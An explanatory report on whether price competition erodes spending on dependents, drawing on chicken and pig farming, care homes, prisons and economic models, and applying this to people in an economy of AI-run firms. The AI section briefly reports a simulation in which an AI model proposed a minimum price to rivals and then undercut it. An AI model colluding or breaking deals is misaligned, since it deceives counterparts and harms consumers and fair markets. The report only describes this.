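# Competition and the Care of Dependent Populations: Farm Animals, People in Care, and Humans in an Economy of AI-Run Firms

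## What it means to depend on firms that compete

Many people, and far more animals, live in conditions that someone else chooses and pays for. A poultry company decides how much floor each chicken gets, and the operator of a care home decides how many staff work the night shift. Where firms compete on price, a firm that spends less on the animals or people in its care can charge less than its rivals. Economists have studied this pressure on farms and in care homes, hospitals and prisons. Their results bear on a newer question. If AI systems ran most firms and most people no longer earned wages, would competition between those firms leave less for people?

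Most adults today can bargain because firms need their work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that around 60% of US output pays for labor, as it has for over a century, and that most consumers' purchasing power comes from that work. If wages disappeared, people would have to live on what they own or on transfer income from the state, a fund or a donor. Those with large holdings of shares or land might do very well, so the concern is for people without them.

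### Who counts as dependent

In this report, a population is dependent if others set the conditions it lives in, if it cannot leave, bargain or provide for itself, and if keeping it costs somebody money. Care spending is what a firm or a state spends on the well-being of such a population.

Dependence by itself does no harm. Small children fit the definition, and most of them do well because their parents want them to and don't have to compete with other parents on cost. Any harm starts when whoever pays for the care has competitors who might spend less on it.

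Farm animals fit this description most closely. A company picks the breed, the feed, the hours of light and the day of slaughter, and the animal has no say in any of it. But the animal is also the product, and a dead or sickly one earns nothing, so the company has its own reason to buy good feed and decent ventilation. Productive care is care spending that pays for itself through higher output or lower losses, and farm animals get a good deal of it. A person on transfer income is not a product, and a firm may get no return from spending on her, so in that respect the comparison with farming may understate the danger. It overstates the danger in other respects, because people would enter an economy of AI-run firms with the right to vote, own property and hire lawyers, which farm animals have never had.

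Care-home residents fit the farm case less closely. Someone with advanced dementia cannot shop around, moving is hard on frail people, and the operator sets the staffing. But a family often chose the home and can complain or sue, and inspectors visit. Some residents are also customers because they pay their own fees, which gives homes a reason to compete on quality as well as price. Prisoners are closer to the farm case because they cannot leave and the paying customer is the government.

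Of the three groups, people who live on transfers fit this description least well. Somebody else sets the amount they receive, and a person whose labor no firm wants cannot easily make up a shortfall. But she can spend the money where she likes, so shops compete for her business, which tends to make goods cheaper and better. She can also move to another town, and she can vote for a party that promises to raise the payment, as pensioners in rich countries have done with some success.

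In a chicken shed, one company pays for the animals' keep and also faces the competition. A person on transfers is supported by the state, not by the firm that sells her bread, so competitive pressure would have to reach her indirectly, through taxes. Taxes are a cost to firms, which can lobby against them or move away to avoid them, and the state pays transfers out of what it can collect. Much of the disagreement about the farm comparison is over whether competitive pressure would still reach her this way.

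### The argument in steps

The argument that competition would leave less for dependent people is a chain:

1. Firms that compete on price look for costs to cut.
2. A firm that declines to cut loses ground to firms that do.
3. Care spending that earns nothing goes first.
4. The political power that could stop the cutting weakens.

Any of these can fail. Some firms earn rent, meaning profit above what they need to stay in business, and can afford not to cut a cost. Some buyers will pay extra for better treatment, so a firm that provides it need not shrink. Care may be productive more often than managers assume. Voters may also keep their power and use it.

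The evidence is best on cost-cutting and on what happens to firms that hold back. Decades of figures are available on chicken and pig companies' margins (revenue minus cost per unit sold), mergers and contracts with farmers. Welfare laws provide something close to a test, because when one country makes its farmers spend more per animal and its neighbor does not, researchers can check whether production moves to the neighbor. Voluntary promises of better treatment provide another, since companies should find it hard to keep promises that cost money if the argument is right. Evidence about AI systems in the same position is newer and comes mostly from simulations. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes one in which a model proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

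To learn whether firms first cut the care that doesn't add to output, we have to look at what happened to the animals' bodies and space as output rose. A firm that cut everything evenly would have cut feed as readily as floor area. Care homes, hospitals and prisons provide evidence about people, since researchers can compare staffing, injuries and deaths under different owners and degrees of competition.

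The political step has the least support, and the farm record adds little because farm animals never had political power to lose. Any protection they have comes from human voters, most of whom also buy cheap meat. For people, the reasoning is mainly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens' representation. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* recommends research on the argument but reports great uncertainty about how likely any version of it is. Pension systems and public funds that have kept paying people with little bargaining power are evidence against the argument.

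### AI-run firms at the end of 2026

An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make most of the decisions about pricing, purchasing, investment and operations, whoever owns it. Even if humans owned every AI-run firm, a person without shares would get nothing from them unless a state or a donor passed on some of the profit.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form for AI-run firms, the "A-corp", which humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and a secure digital certificate would identify which actions legally count as the firm's. Present law does not go this far. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires directors to be natural persons, so a company there that hands its decisions to AI systems still has humans on its board, even if they decide nothing.

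Arbel and colleagues also expect competition to eliminate badly organized A-corps, which would waste their money and computing power until they ran out. They see this as an advantage of the proposal, because the surviving firms would pursue coherent goals and therefore respond to the threat of damages. But competition would presumably also eliminate a firm whose AI managers spent freely on people for no return, which is the second step of the chain in a new setting.

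The firms that come closest to the definition today are tiny. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but bad at noticing lucrative opportunities. For a second phase, the company used newer models, revised the instructions and added tools. Anthropic reports that the shop became much better at sourcing goods and setting prices that left a margin, but that some customers could still exploit the model's tendency to please.

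Anthropic's partner in this was Andon Labs, a startup that wants to build "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", according to Y Combinator's profile, *Andon Labs*. The startup has since moved on to real premises. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with sub-agents for procurement, logistics and messages to customers, while humans do the physical work.

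The San Francisco branch, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude. Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing, customers and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Accounts differ on how much it decides alone. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's own site, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or a strategic question comes up. An SFGate reporter's impression was that humans still had to rubber-stamp everything. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes that report and a clerk who said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that keeps a checklist.

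A staffing decision in August 2026 shows how Luna and humans divide the work. Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Luna had first needed a reminder of the lateness policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

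Neither of Andon Labs' shops makes money. By September, Luna's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000. The other shop, a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini, started in mid-April with $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within a month it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Mona had arranged the electricity, the job advertisements and the permit for outdoor seating, but had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes for a menu with no tomato dish. Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could take in at one time. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that most days in November still brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days the fees for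 running the AI matched or exceeded the takings.

Online businesses suit AI systems better because they don't need anyone to do manual work. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, has bought three small digital businesses and put a network of agents called Steve in charge of them. One has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another is 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Three businesses are too few to separate skill from luck. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, but the agents have more authority than the "AI chief executives" of earlier years, which PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* describes as decision-support tools at companies where human executives made the major decisions. International Business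 Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) reports on an intermediate form, the company with a single human, in which founders use teams of AI agents instead of employees for work ranging from sales email to monitoring the accounts.

So AI-run firms exist in December 2026, if the term includes firms whose investment decisions humans still mostly make or approve. The losses in San Francisco and Stockholm are a poor guide to how later models will perform, because the office shop improved so much between its two phases. More trials are coming. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that would let anyone hand a business over to agents with access to its email, phone and bank account.

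The trials offer almost no evidence yet of how such firms would treat people who depend on them. A shop that can use up $40,000 in five months and stay open is not under much pressure from its rivals. Andon Labs also employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay, Fortune reports, so Luna has little room to save money at their expense. That is a decent way to run an experiment on human workers, but it also keeps the experiment from measuring how Luna would treat them under competitive pressure.

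### Why look at chickens and pigs

Modern barns are the best place to find a long record of firms that face this pressure and house a dependent population. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, typically live in long, low sheds in flocks of more than twenty thousand, on wood shavings or similar litter, with automatic fans, feed lines and water lines. The chicks arrive a day old and leave for slaughter at around six weeks. In the United States, farmers usually raise them under contract for an integrator, a company that owns the birds, the feed and the slaughter plants.

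Pigs live longer and in more stages. A breeding sow on a conventional farm lives indoors on a concrete floor, often slatted so that manure falls through. In many countries she spends much or all of her nearly four-month pregnancy in a gestation crate, a stall in which she cannot turn around. Her piglets move to other pens and reach slaughter weight at about six months.

These industries took their present form over the second half of the twentieth century, so researchers have decades of change to study, compared with months for trials of AI-run shops. The companies weigh the birds, count the deaths and track how much feed goes into each pound of meat, because all three affect their profit. Veterinary scientists have also counted cases of lameness, injury and disease. Researchers can therefore see which kinds of care companies kept up and which they let go, and compare that with what each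 kind earned.

These cases can show that the mechanism exists and how strong its effects have been in industries where the dependents had no vote and most customers wanted a low price. They are not enough to predict how much it would affect people living on transfers. That depends on the differences already described, especially who pays for their support and whether they can still vote on it.

The farm record is also useful because the law varies while the animals and the economics stay much the same. The European Union banned barren cages for laying hens from 2012, but many American states still allow them. Britain banned the gestation crate in 1999, years before the EU restricted it, but kept importing pork from countries where farmers still used it.

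## How price competition decides what gets spent on care

A simple model illustrates how much a farm company would spend on its animals if it wanted only to keep its costs down. Its numbers are chosen to simplify the arithmetic and are not estimates of real farm costs.

### Care that pays for itself

Let k be care spending per chicken, in cents, and let a(k) be the value of the extra output it brings. The first few cents add a lot of output, because birds without water or fresh air die, and later cents add less. If a bird costs 300 cents before any of this spending, its net cost is 300 + k − a(k). That cost is lowest when one more cent of care brings in one more cent of output, or a′(k) = 1. A firm that spends less than this misses out on profit, while each cent spent beyond it returns less than a cent.

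Suppose a(k) = 12√k. Then a′(k) = 6/√k, which equals 1 when k is 36. A company that spends 36 cents on care for each bird gets back 72 cents of output, so its net cost is 264 cents a bird. A company that spends 100 cents gets back 120 cents, and its net cost is 280 cents a bird. If the market price is 274 cents, the first company earns 10 cents a bird and the second loses 6.

Price competition therefore encourages farms to spend the first 36 cents, which are productive care, and discourages them from spending the other 64. Those 64 cents may do the bird just as much good, but a(k) measures only saleable meat. It includes the benefit of a fan that prevents deaths in a heat wave, but not the benefit of a perch that birds like to sit on.

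Now let v(k) be the premium that buyers pay for care they can see. Spending more on care is then profitable until a′(k) + v′(k) = 1, where the last cent spent adds one cent of output and premium combined. With v(k) = 4√k, that happens at 64 cents.

| Care spending (k) | Output gained, a(k) | Cost per bird | Premium, v(k) | Cost minus premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 36 | 72 | 264 | 24 | 240 |
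| 64 | 96 | 268 | 32 | 236 |
| 100 | 120 | 280 | 40 | 240 |

With the premium, the company that spends 64 cents makes 4 cents more on each bird than the one that spends 36. Even the company that spends 100 cents does as well as the one that spends 36.

### Dependents who produce nothing

Most care-home residents produce nothing that the home can sell, so for them a(k) is zero and the condition becomes v′(k) = 1. With the same premium as in the chicken example, spending falls from 64 cents to 4, because most of the spending on the chicken paid for itself by increasing what the farm could sell. Without any premium, spending falls to zero unless a law or the owner's conscience keeps it higher.

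Spending on care therefore depends heavily on who pays the premium and what they can see. A resident who pays her own fees presumably values her comfort far more than a shopper values a chicken's, so v(k) may be large. A prisoner's comfort earns the operator only what the government will pay for it. The model applies to people on transfer income only where a firm or a state decides directly how much to spend on them.

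These conditions don't depend on how many rivals a firm has. A profit-maximizing monopolist would spend as much on each chicken as a firm with rivals would, but charge more for it and keep the difference. Competition changes care spending only at firms whose owners or managers would otherwise not maximize profit, because they are kind, badly informed or lazy.

### Incentives and selection

Competition can change what such firms do in two ways, one of which is through incentives. A manager who knows roughly what care costs and earns, and whose job depends on profit, will cut the care that doesn't pay for itself. The prospect of closing is enough to cause this, even if no firm closes.

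The other way is selection, which works even if no manager knows any of this. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) dropped the assumption that firms maximize profit, because they have incomplete information and cannot foresee the future. He treated the economy as a process that selects among firms' actions, much as natural selection works on organisms. According to Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian*, he concluded that the firms that survive are those whose managers came close to maximizing profit "by luck or by design". Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, point out that economists can therefore make useful predictions about firms that cannot calculate as the textbooks assume. A farmer who spends 36 cents a bird out of habit may outlast a neighbor who spends 100 cents out of kindness, even if neither has worked out the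 returns.

Selection can favor companies that spend less on care even if none go bankrupt. Suppose the company that earns 10 cents a bird competes with one that spends 84 cents on care and just breaks even at a price of 274 cents. Both put their profits into new barns, and room for one more bird a year costs 264 cents. The first company then grows by 3.8% a year, while the second doesn't grow. If they started at the same size, the second would have about a third of their combined output after twenty years. Its birds would be no worse off, but most of the two companies' chickens would live at the first.

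A campaign that persuades a manager to spend more on care changes an incentive or a value. That may be enough where selection is weak, but where it is strong, the persuaded firm shrinks and the average bird gains little. Selection can also be slow, as the twenty years in the example suggest. And because it acts on a firm's total cost, a company with an unusually efficient slaughter plant could afford generous care for decades.

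### The treadmill

In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described how a new farming technique starts as an advantage and becomes necessary for staying in business. He called this the treadmill. The Weltagrarbericht, an international assessment of agriculture, explains that farmers who adopt a cheaper or more productive technology early make a windfall because they still sell at the old price. As others copy them, total production rises and the price starts to fall. The remaining farmers then have to sell at the lower price with their old costs, so they must adopt the technology or stop farming.

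CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) connects the treadmill to the long decline in farm prices. Rising productivity and acreage generally make supply grow faster than demand, so prices fall over the long run.

In the chicken example, an invention that saves 12 cents a bird raises its first users' margin from 10 cents to 22. Once most companies have it and the price has dropped by the same 12 cents, to 262, buyers get the whole saving and the margin is back at 10 cents. A company that still spends 264 cents to produce a bird loses 2 cents on each one.

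If an invention saves money by giving birds less room, the birds are worse off and the producers make no lasting gain. Each producer may dislike the change and still have good reason to adopt it. But price competition spreads anything that lowers costs, so a vaccine that saves money by preventing deaths would also reach every shed.

### Savings that a contract cannot rule out

A chicken company that cuts productive care produces less meat and bears the loss itself, but a contractor that runs a prison for the government may be able to cut care and leave the damage to others. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models the prison case. At the time, private prisons held about 3% of American prisoners.

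In their model, a government wants a service and can either employ a manager or hire a contractor. The contract sets a price for a basic service but leaves much open, since nobody can foresee every decision about guards, food or training. Whoever runs the prison can put effort into two things:

- **Cutting costs.** Effort e saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e).
- **Improving quality.** Effort i raises quality by β(i), after its cost.

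Neither one breaches the contract. From society's point of view, cost cutting should stop where the last unit of effort saves just enough to cover its own cost and the damage it causes, so c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. Effort on quality should continue until β′(i) = 1.

A private contractor controls the prison and can cut costs without the government's approval. He keeps the whole saving while the government bears the damage, so he cuts costs too far, to the point where c′(e) = 1. To earn anything from a quality improvement, he has to negotiate a new price with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. He therefore stops improving quality too early, at the point where half of β′(i) equals 1.

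A public manager needs the government's permission to cut costs or improve quality. Because she has to bargain with a government that cares about quality, she takes into account the damage that cost cutting does to it. But she gets at most half of the net gain from either change, and less if the government could replace her and use her idea without her. So she does too little of both.

Suppose, in another made-up example that covers only cost cutting, that e dollars' worth of effort saves 8√e dollars and does e dollars of damage. Society gains most at e = 4, where $4 of effort saves $16 and does $4 of damage, for a net gain of $8. The contractor chooses e = 16, which saves him $32 for $16 of effort but does $16 of damage, so society gains nothing. A public manager whom the government couldn't replace would choose about 1.8, and society would gain about $7. If each dollar of effort did only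 a tenth as much damage, society would gain about $14 with the contractor and about $11 with the public manager.

Hart and colleagues prove that costs are always lower under a private contractor, but quality may be higher or lower because the contractor also has a stronger incentive to improve it. The case for public provision is clearest when the harm from cost cuts nearly equals the savings, but it also requires that either quality improvements matter little or public employees have reasonably strong incentives of their own. Dishonest politics can tip the choice either way. A corrupt politician may collect a larger bribe by privatizing, and one who wants the votes of public-sector unions may keep too many services public.

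The contractor in this model cuts too far because he controls the building, and he would do so even if he had no rivals. Competition could solve the problem if customers bought the service directly, could judge its quality and had competing suppliers at every quality level. A drop in quality would then lower the price the contractor could charge, so he would choose the best amount of both kinds of effort.

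Prisoners cannot shop around like this, and Hart and colleagues doubt that patients can judge the quality of their health care. The main version of the model also makes an assumption that favors prisoners, which is that the official wants what is good for society, and this may include well-fed and healthy inmates. An official who didn't care how prisoners lived would have no reason to refuse a saving that harmed them.

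### Owners who would pay to behave well

A firm's owner may dislike savings that cause harm and still make them. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) assumes that owners value ethical conduct and, as with most things they value, buy more of it when they are richer.

Child labor is his first example. Hiring children is cheaper than hiring adults, even after allowing for the difference in output, so a firm that does it can lower its price. Its competitors then earn less. Some have to hire children too or close. Others can still afford to refuse, but their owners are now poorer and willing to give up less money to do so.

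The same reasoning explains why some kinds of corruption spread faster than others. A bribe that gets a firm out of its taxes lowers its costs, which puts pressure on competitors to pay one too. If a firm has to pay a bribe on top of the normal fee for a permit, its costs rise, so it has every reason to complain. Competition for official posts can still spread both kinds, because in some countries the posts go to the highest bidders, who are the people expecting to collect the most in bribes.

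Moral pressure therefore works best on firms that earn rents. Shleifer mentions Nike, whose brand earns enough that protests can discourage it from using child labor. A subcontractor with no rents can't respond the same way, even if its managers sincerely agree with the protesters. Shleifer also expects little from regulation where the state is bad at enforcing it.

But a rent only allows an owner to spend more on care. If the price of a chicken were 290 cents, the company that spends 36 cents on care would earn 26 cents a bird. It could raise its care spending to 100 cents and still earn 10 cents. An owner who didn't care about chickens would keep the 26 cents instead, so weak competition protects dependents only if the firms they depend on have decent owners.

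Shleifer is nevertheless hopeful about the long run, because competition also drives economic growth. He argues that as societies get richer, they pay more for ethical behavior, both when they shop and through government enforcement, and their ideas of what is ethical become less tribal. He doesn't expect shoppers to solve the problem soon, since most want cheaper shoes and don't much care who makes them.

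In the chicken model, richer buyers might double the premium to 8√k. Spending on care would then rise from 64 to 100 cents for a chicken, and from 4 to 16 cents for a dependent who produces nothing. Shleifer argues from examples and doesn't estimate how fast such a premium grows with income. His argument also holds only if the new income goes to people who will spend some of it on others.

### When competition does no harm

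Livestock farmers sometimes defend cages by saying that without them the country would import cheaper, less humane meat. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) examines this kind of excuse. In its basic model, owners value ethical conduct as well as profit, and the intensity of competition does not affect how ethically they choose to act.

This result holds because two effects of stronger competition cancel exactly in the model. Customers leave more readily, so a firm that passes the cost of behaving well on to customers loses more sales. But competition also lowers margins, so each lost sale costs the firm less.

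The chicken example can include this with one more term. Let w(k) be the value, in cents, that an owner privately puts on the care of one bird. She chooses the k at which a′(k) + v′(k) + w′(k) = 1, and the number of rivals again does not appear in this condition. If employees accept lower wages to work for a decent firm, or investors accept lower returns, their concern adds to the left-hand side and raises k further.

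Dewatripont and Tirole need three conditions for this:

1. Owners, buyers, workers and investors care about consequences, in proportion to the amount they make or trade. Harm to two birds counts twice as much as harm to one.
2. Firms can adjust their prices freely.
3. The cost of behaving better rises in proportion to output.

The first condition fails if an owner objects to cruelty itself, regardless of how many birds are involved. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) found in an earlier draft of *The Morality of Markets* that competition then erodes her standards if it makes each firm larger, because more money is at stake, and strengthens them if new entrants make each firm smaller. The third condition fails when part of the cost is fixed. For example, a full-time vet costs more per animal on a small farm.

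When a state pays for care, it often fixes the price. If it sets the fee for every resident, care homes can compete only on what they offer. More competition then improves conduct that buyers value, and a higher fee usually does too, because each resident brings in more revenue. But more competition worsens conduct when buyers gain from misconduct, as when an official awards a contract in return for a bribe.

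A firm's price also can't stay below its cost for long. Suppose an owner's private value for care is w(k) = 8√k and buyers pay no premium. She would like to spend 100 cents on care for each bird, which brings her total cost to 280 cents a bird. She can do this at a market price of 290, but at 274 she would lose 6 cents a bird. Unless somebody covers her losses, the most she can spend at that price and still break even is 84 cents. Although her values stay the same, this limit falls to 64 cents at a price of 268 and to 36 cents at 264, which is what an owner who placed no private value on care would spend.

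Dewatripont and Tirole call the general version a race to the ethical bottom. In the 2023 paper they prove it for markets where buyers gain from bad conduct. In the chicken example buyers are indifferent, and the cost of care alone is enough to cause the race. They also show that when buyers gain from bad conduct and competition is intense, a single for-profit entrant can force a group of nonprofits to lower their standards to its own. They favor protecting nonprofits from for-profit rivals over weakening competition in general. The concern of workers and investors still has an effect even in these markets, because it lowers costs for every firm that behaves well.

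So the model supports a worry about care that depends on an unusually generous owner, but gives little support to a general complaint about markets. The unchanged level of care may still be poor. If neither the owners nor anyone who deals with them values a chicken's comfort, a monopolist also spends 36 cents on its care.

### Premiums that firms have to share

Buyers can reward a firm only for conduct they know about. The 2022 draft also covers buyers who learn of a firm's conduct only some of the time, for instance through a press scandal. If they find out half the time, the premium counts half as much, and spending on care in the chicken example falls from 64 to 49 cents. The number of competitors still doesn't affect how much firms spend.

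The answer changes if, as Baland and Ferroni (2026) assume in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, buyers know only how an industry behaves on average. Each of n firms then pays the full cost of its own good conduct but receives only 1/n of the resulting premium, because its rivals share in the better reputation. The condition in the chicken model becomes a′(k) + v′(k)/n = 1. A single company would spend 64 cents on each bird, compared with about 42 cents with four companies and about 38 cents with ten.

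The effect is far stronger for dependents who produce nothing, because the premium was the only source of money for their care. Four firms would spend a quarter of a cent instead of 4 cents.

Baland and Ferroni mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which one firm's misconduct damaged the reputation of a whole industry. They see labels as one remedy, because a trusted label lets a firm earn the premium for its own conduct. Shareholders who own parts of every firm in the industry would also help, since each firm would then give some weight to how its conduct affects the others' profits. A price cartel would not help, because each member would still have the same reason to leave good conduct to the others. If buyers reward bad conduct, the result reverses, and more competitors lead to better behavior.

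Ponthiere and Stevens (2025), in *The morality of markets. A critique*, similarly argue that markets pass on moral values imperfectly and so produce too little ethical conduct even when some suppliers are highly ethical. How far this applies depends on what buyers can find out. A family that visits a care home every week learns something about it, but a shopper almost never sees the shed a chicken came from. Unlabeled supermarket chicken is therefore probably closer to Baland and Ferroni's version than to Dewatripont and Tirole's.

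## Margins, consolidation and contracts in chicken and pig production

In 1992 more than 240,000 American farms kept pigs. By 2009 only about 71,000 did, but the number of pigs had hardly changed. McBride and Key (2013) traced this consolidation in *U.S. Hog Production From 1992 to 2009*, using surveys by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Farms with at least 2,000 pigs held 28% of the national herd in 1992 and 86% in 2009.

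### Fewer and larger pig farms

The average pig farm sold 945 animals in 1992 and 8,721 in 2015, according to Davis, Dimitri and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Hog Production*. Over the same years, the real cost of adding 100 pounds to a pig fell by 59%.

McBride and Key attribute almost half of the productivity gain to farms getting larger. Much of the rest came from new technology. On finishing farms, which fatten pigs for slaughter, output per unit of all inputs combined grew 6.7% a year from 1992 to 1998, but only 1.6% a year from 2004 to 2009. By then, 91% of these farms' output came from operations so large that growing further would hardly have lowered their costs.

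*The U.S. Hog Industry* (Gillespie, Raff and colleagues, 2026), a USDA update, suggests that the number of large pig farms has levelled off. The number that sell 5,000 or more pigs a year rose sixfold between 1982 and 2002 but has stayed between 7,000 and 8,000 since then. In 2022, 60,809 farms had pigs, but most kept only a few, and the 17,319 farms with at least 25 pigs held 99% of the herd.

Small farms still have much higher costs. In 2020, finishing farms with fewer than 2,000 pigs spent $85.85 per hundredweight of gain, while those with 10,000 or more spent $61.21. A large farm could have used part of that advantage of about $25 to give its pigs more room and still undersold a small farm, but most of the pork it competed with came from other large farms with the same advantage.

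### Who owns the animals and who owns the barns

Chicken integrators own hatcheries, feed mills, trucks and slaughter plants, an arrangement called vertical integration. They deliver chicks, feed and veterinary services to farmers, called growers, who provide the houses and labor and usually pay for heating. Contract growers raised 97% of American broilers in 2011, according to MacDonald's *Technology, Organization, and Financial Performance in U.S. Broiler Production* (2014).

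One reason for this arrangement is timing. Broilers go to slaughter at 3.5 to 9 pounds, and a plant runs best when all the birds in a week are about the same size. The company therefore has to match the flow of chicks, feed and trucks to the plant's schedule. It also wants growers close by, because long trips cost money and kill birds. The average grower was 34 miles from the plant.

Pig production moved toward the same model later and less completely. Davis and colleagues report that contract farms raised 5% of pigs in 1992 and 69% in 2015. Gillespie and colleagues put the share at 77% of production in USDA's 2020 survey. But in the Census of Agriculture, the share of the herd held by contractors and their growers fell from 67% in 2017 to 65% in 2022, so contracting may have stopped spreading.

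Contracts let a company expand without paying for barns, because the growers borrow the money to build them. Ownership of the pigs is therefore more concentrated than the number of farms suggests. In 2009 the 130 largest owners held 57% of all American pigs, and Smithfield Foods alone had more than 900,000 sows.

This arrangement also splits decisions about care. The integrator chooses the breed, the feed and usually how many animals to deliver, while the grower pays for the building and looks after the animals each day. An improvement to the barn may save the integrator feed but cost the grower money, so the contract has to give the grower a reason to make it.

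### How a tournament contract sets pay

Pig growers usually receive an agreed fee, but most broiler growers have a tournament contract, which bases their pay on how they perform relative to others who deliver in the same week. In 2011, 94% of broiler contracts tied pay to performance, and 93% of those used this kind of comparison.

For each flock, the company adds up the cost of the chicks, feed and medicine it supplied and divides the total by the pounds of live chicken that reached the plant. This is the grower's settlement cost. The company then calculates the same figure for all the flocks delivered that week and pays each grower, per pound:

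p = b + s(C − c)

Here b is the base fee, c is the grower's own settlement cost, C is the group's average and s is the share of the gap between C and c that the contract passes on. Some contracts pass on the whole gap (s = 1), and others perhaps half.

MacDonald gives an example based on a real settlement sheet with the numbers changed. A grower received 88,000 chicks and delivered 334,391 pounds of live birds at a settlement cost of 34.24 cents a pound, compared with a group average of 33.64 cents. The company subtracted the whole 0.60-cent gap from the base fee of 5.55 cents, then added an energy allowance of 0.20 cents. The final fee was 5.15 cents a pound, or $17,221 for the flock. A cost less than 2% above average reduced the grower's pay by about a tenth.

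A made-up example with three growers shows what happens when they improve. All three deliver the same weight, the base fee is 5.5 cents, and the contract passes on the whole gap. All figures are in cents per pound.

| Grower | Cost at first | Pay at first | Cost if only Carl improves | Pay | Cost if all improve by 2 cents | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 32 | 7.5 | 32 | 6.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
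| Ben | 34 | 5.5 | 34 | 4.5 | 32 | 5.5 |
| Carl | 36 | 3.5 | 33 | 5.5 | 34 | 3.5 |
| Average | 34 | 5.5 | 33 | 5.5 | 32 | 5.5 |

If only Carl improves, he earns 2 cents more and Ann and Ben each earn 1 cent less. If all three cut their costs by 2 cents, nobody's pay changes and the company saves 2 cents on every pound.

This holds for any group, because C is the group's total cost divided by its total pounds. If each grower's difference from C is multiplied by the pounds that grower delivered, the results add up to zero. The premiums and deductions therefore also add up to zero, and average pay per pound equals the base fee however well the growers do.

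Each grower still has a strong reason to improve. In a group of n growers with equal deliveries, a grower who saves a cent lowers the group's average cost by 1/n of a cent and so keeps 1 − 1/n of the saving. MacDonald estimates that a typical plant takes birds from about twelve growers in a week, so a grower would keep eleven-twelfths of the saving. In a tournament, one grower's improvement lowers the others' pay in the same week, whereas on the treadmill early adopters profit until the market price falls.

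If better results require newer fans or longer hours, the company may have to raise the base fee to keep its growers and replace those who retire. The average fee rose from 5 cents a pound in 2006 to 5.77 cents in 2011, although part of the increase compensated growers for fuel bills that some integrators had stopped paying.

The comparison also protects growers. If a heat wave or disease outbreak raises everyone's costs, the growers' relative positions don't change, and the company bears the loss. Changes in the prices of feed and chicken don't affect their pay either. But a grower can lose money simply because one or two exceptional growers deliver in the same week.

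The contract encourages growers to care for the birds in ways that save feed or prevent deaths. According to MacDonald, good growers keep the feeders and drinkers working, control temperature and humidity, and avoid disturbing the flock. If a grower spends her own money on something that the birds enjoy but that doesn't affect their weight or survival, her settlement cost stays the same and she earns less.

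Contracts can pay for other things when a buyer wants them. As restaurants and shops began to market chicken raised without antibiotics, growers who didn't use antibiotics to promote growth received higher base fees. MacDonald thinks this was probably because they spent more on sanitation and used less of their houses' capacity.

### What growers earn

Growers earned low returns on equity in 2011. Return on equity here means a farm's net income after subtracting the estimated value of the family's unpaid work and management, divided by the farm's net worth.

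| Type of farm, 2011 | Average return on equity |
|---|---|
| Broiler growers with 1–2 houses | −2.1% |
| Broiler growers with 3–4 houses | 0.9% |
| Broiler growers with 5–6 houses | 1.5% |
| Broiler growers with 7 or more houses | 2.7% |
| All US farms with sales of $50,000–$350,000 | −0.7% |
| All US farms with sales of $350,000–$999,999 | 5.3% |
| All US farms with sales of at least $1 million | 11.1% |

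Corporations in manufacturing, mining and trade earned 16–17% after tax. But most growers run small farms. Almost two-thirds have three to six houses. These farms averaged between $190,000 and $285,000 in gross cash income and did slightly better than other farms with similar gross incomes. MacDonald also warns that 2011 may have been a poor year, because companies placed fewer birds late in the year. The returns also depend on how the family's work is valued.

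Growers' median household income was $68,445, compared with $50,504 for all American households and $57,050 for all farm households. Most growers also lived in a house that the farm business paid for, a benefit these figures leave out.

Much of that income came from outside farming, however. Households with one or two broiler houses received about $17,000 from farming and $54,500 from other jobs, pensions and similar sources. Those with three or four houses received about half their income from farming. Incomes also varied widely. The lowest-earning fifth of grower households had $18,782 or less, a lower cutoff than for the country as a whole, and the highest-earning fifth had at least $143,294. Growers as a group are not poor, but they take large risks for a low return on their capital.

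That low return matters to the chickens because growers pay for the sheds. Between 2009 and 2011, integrators required 29% of growers to make capital investments, at an average cost of $142,110. Better housing helps keep birds healthy and raises productivity, and MacDonald asks whether growers will keep investing in it at such returns.

### Pig prices below the cost of production

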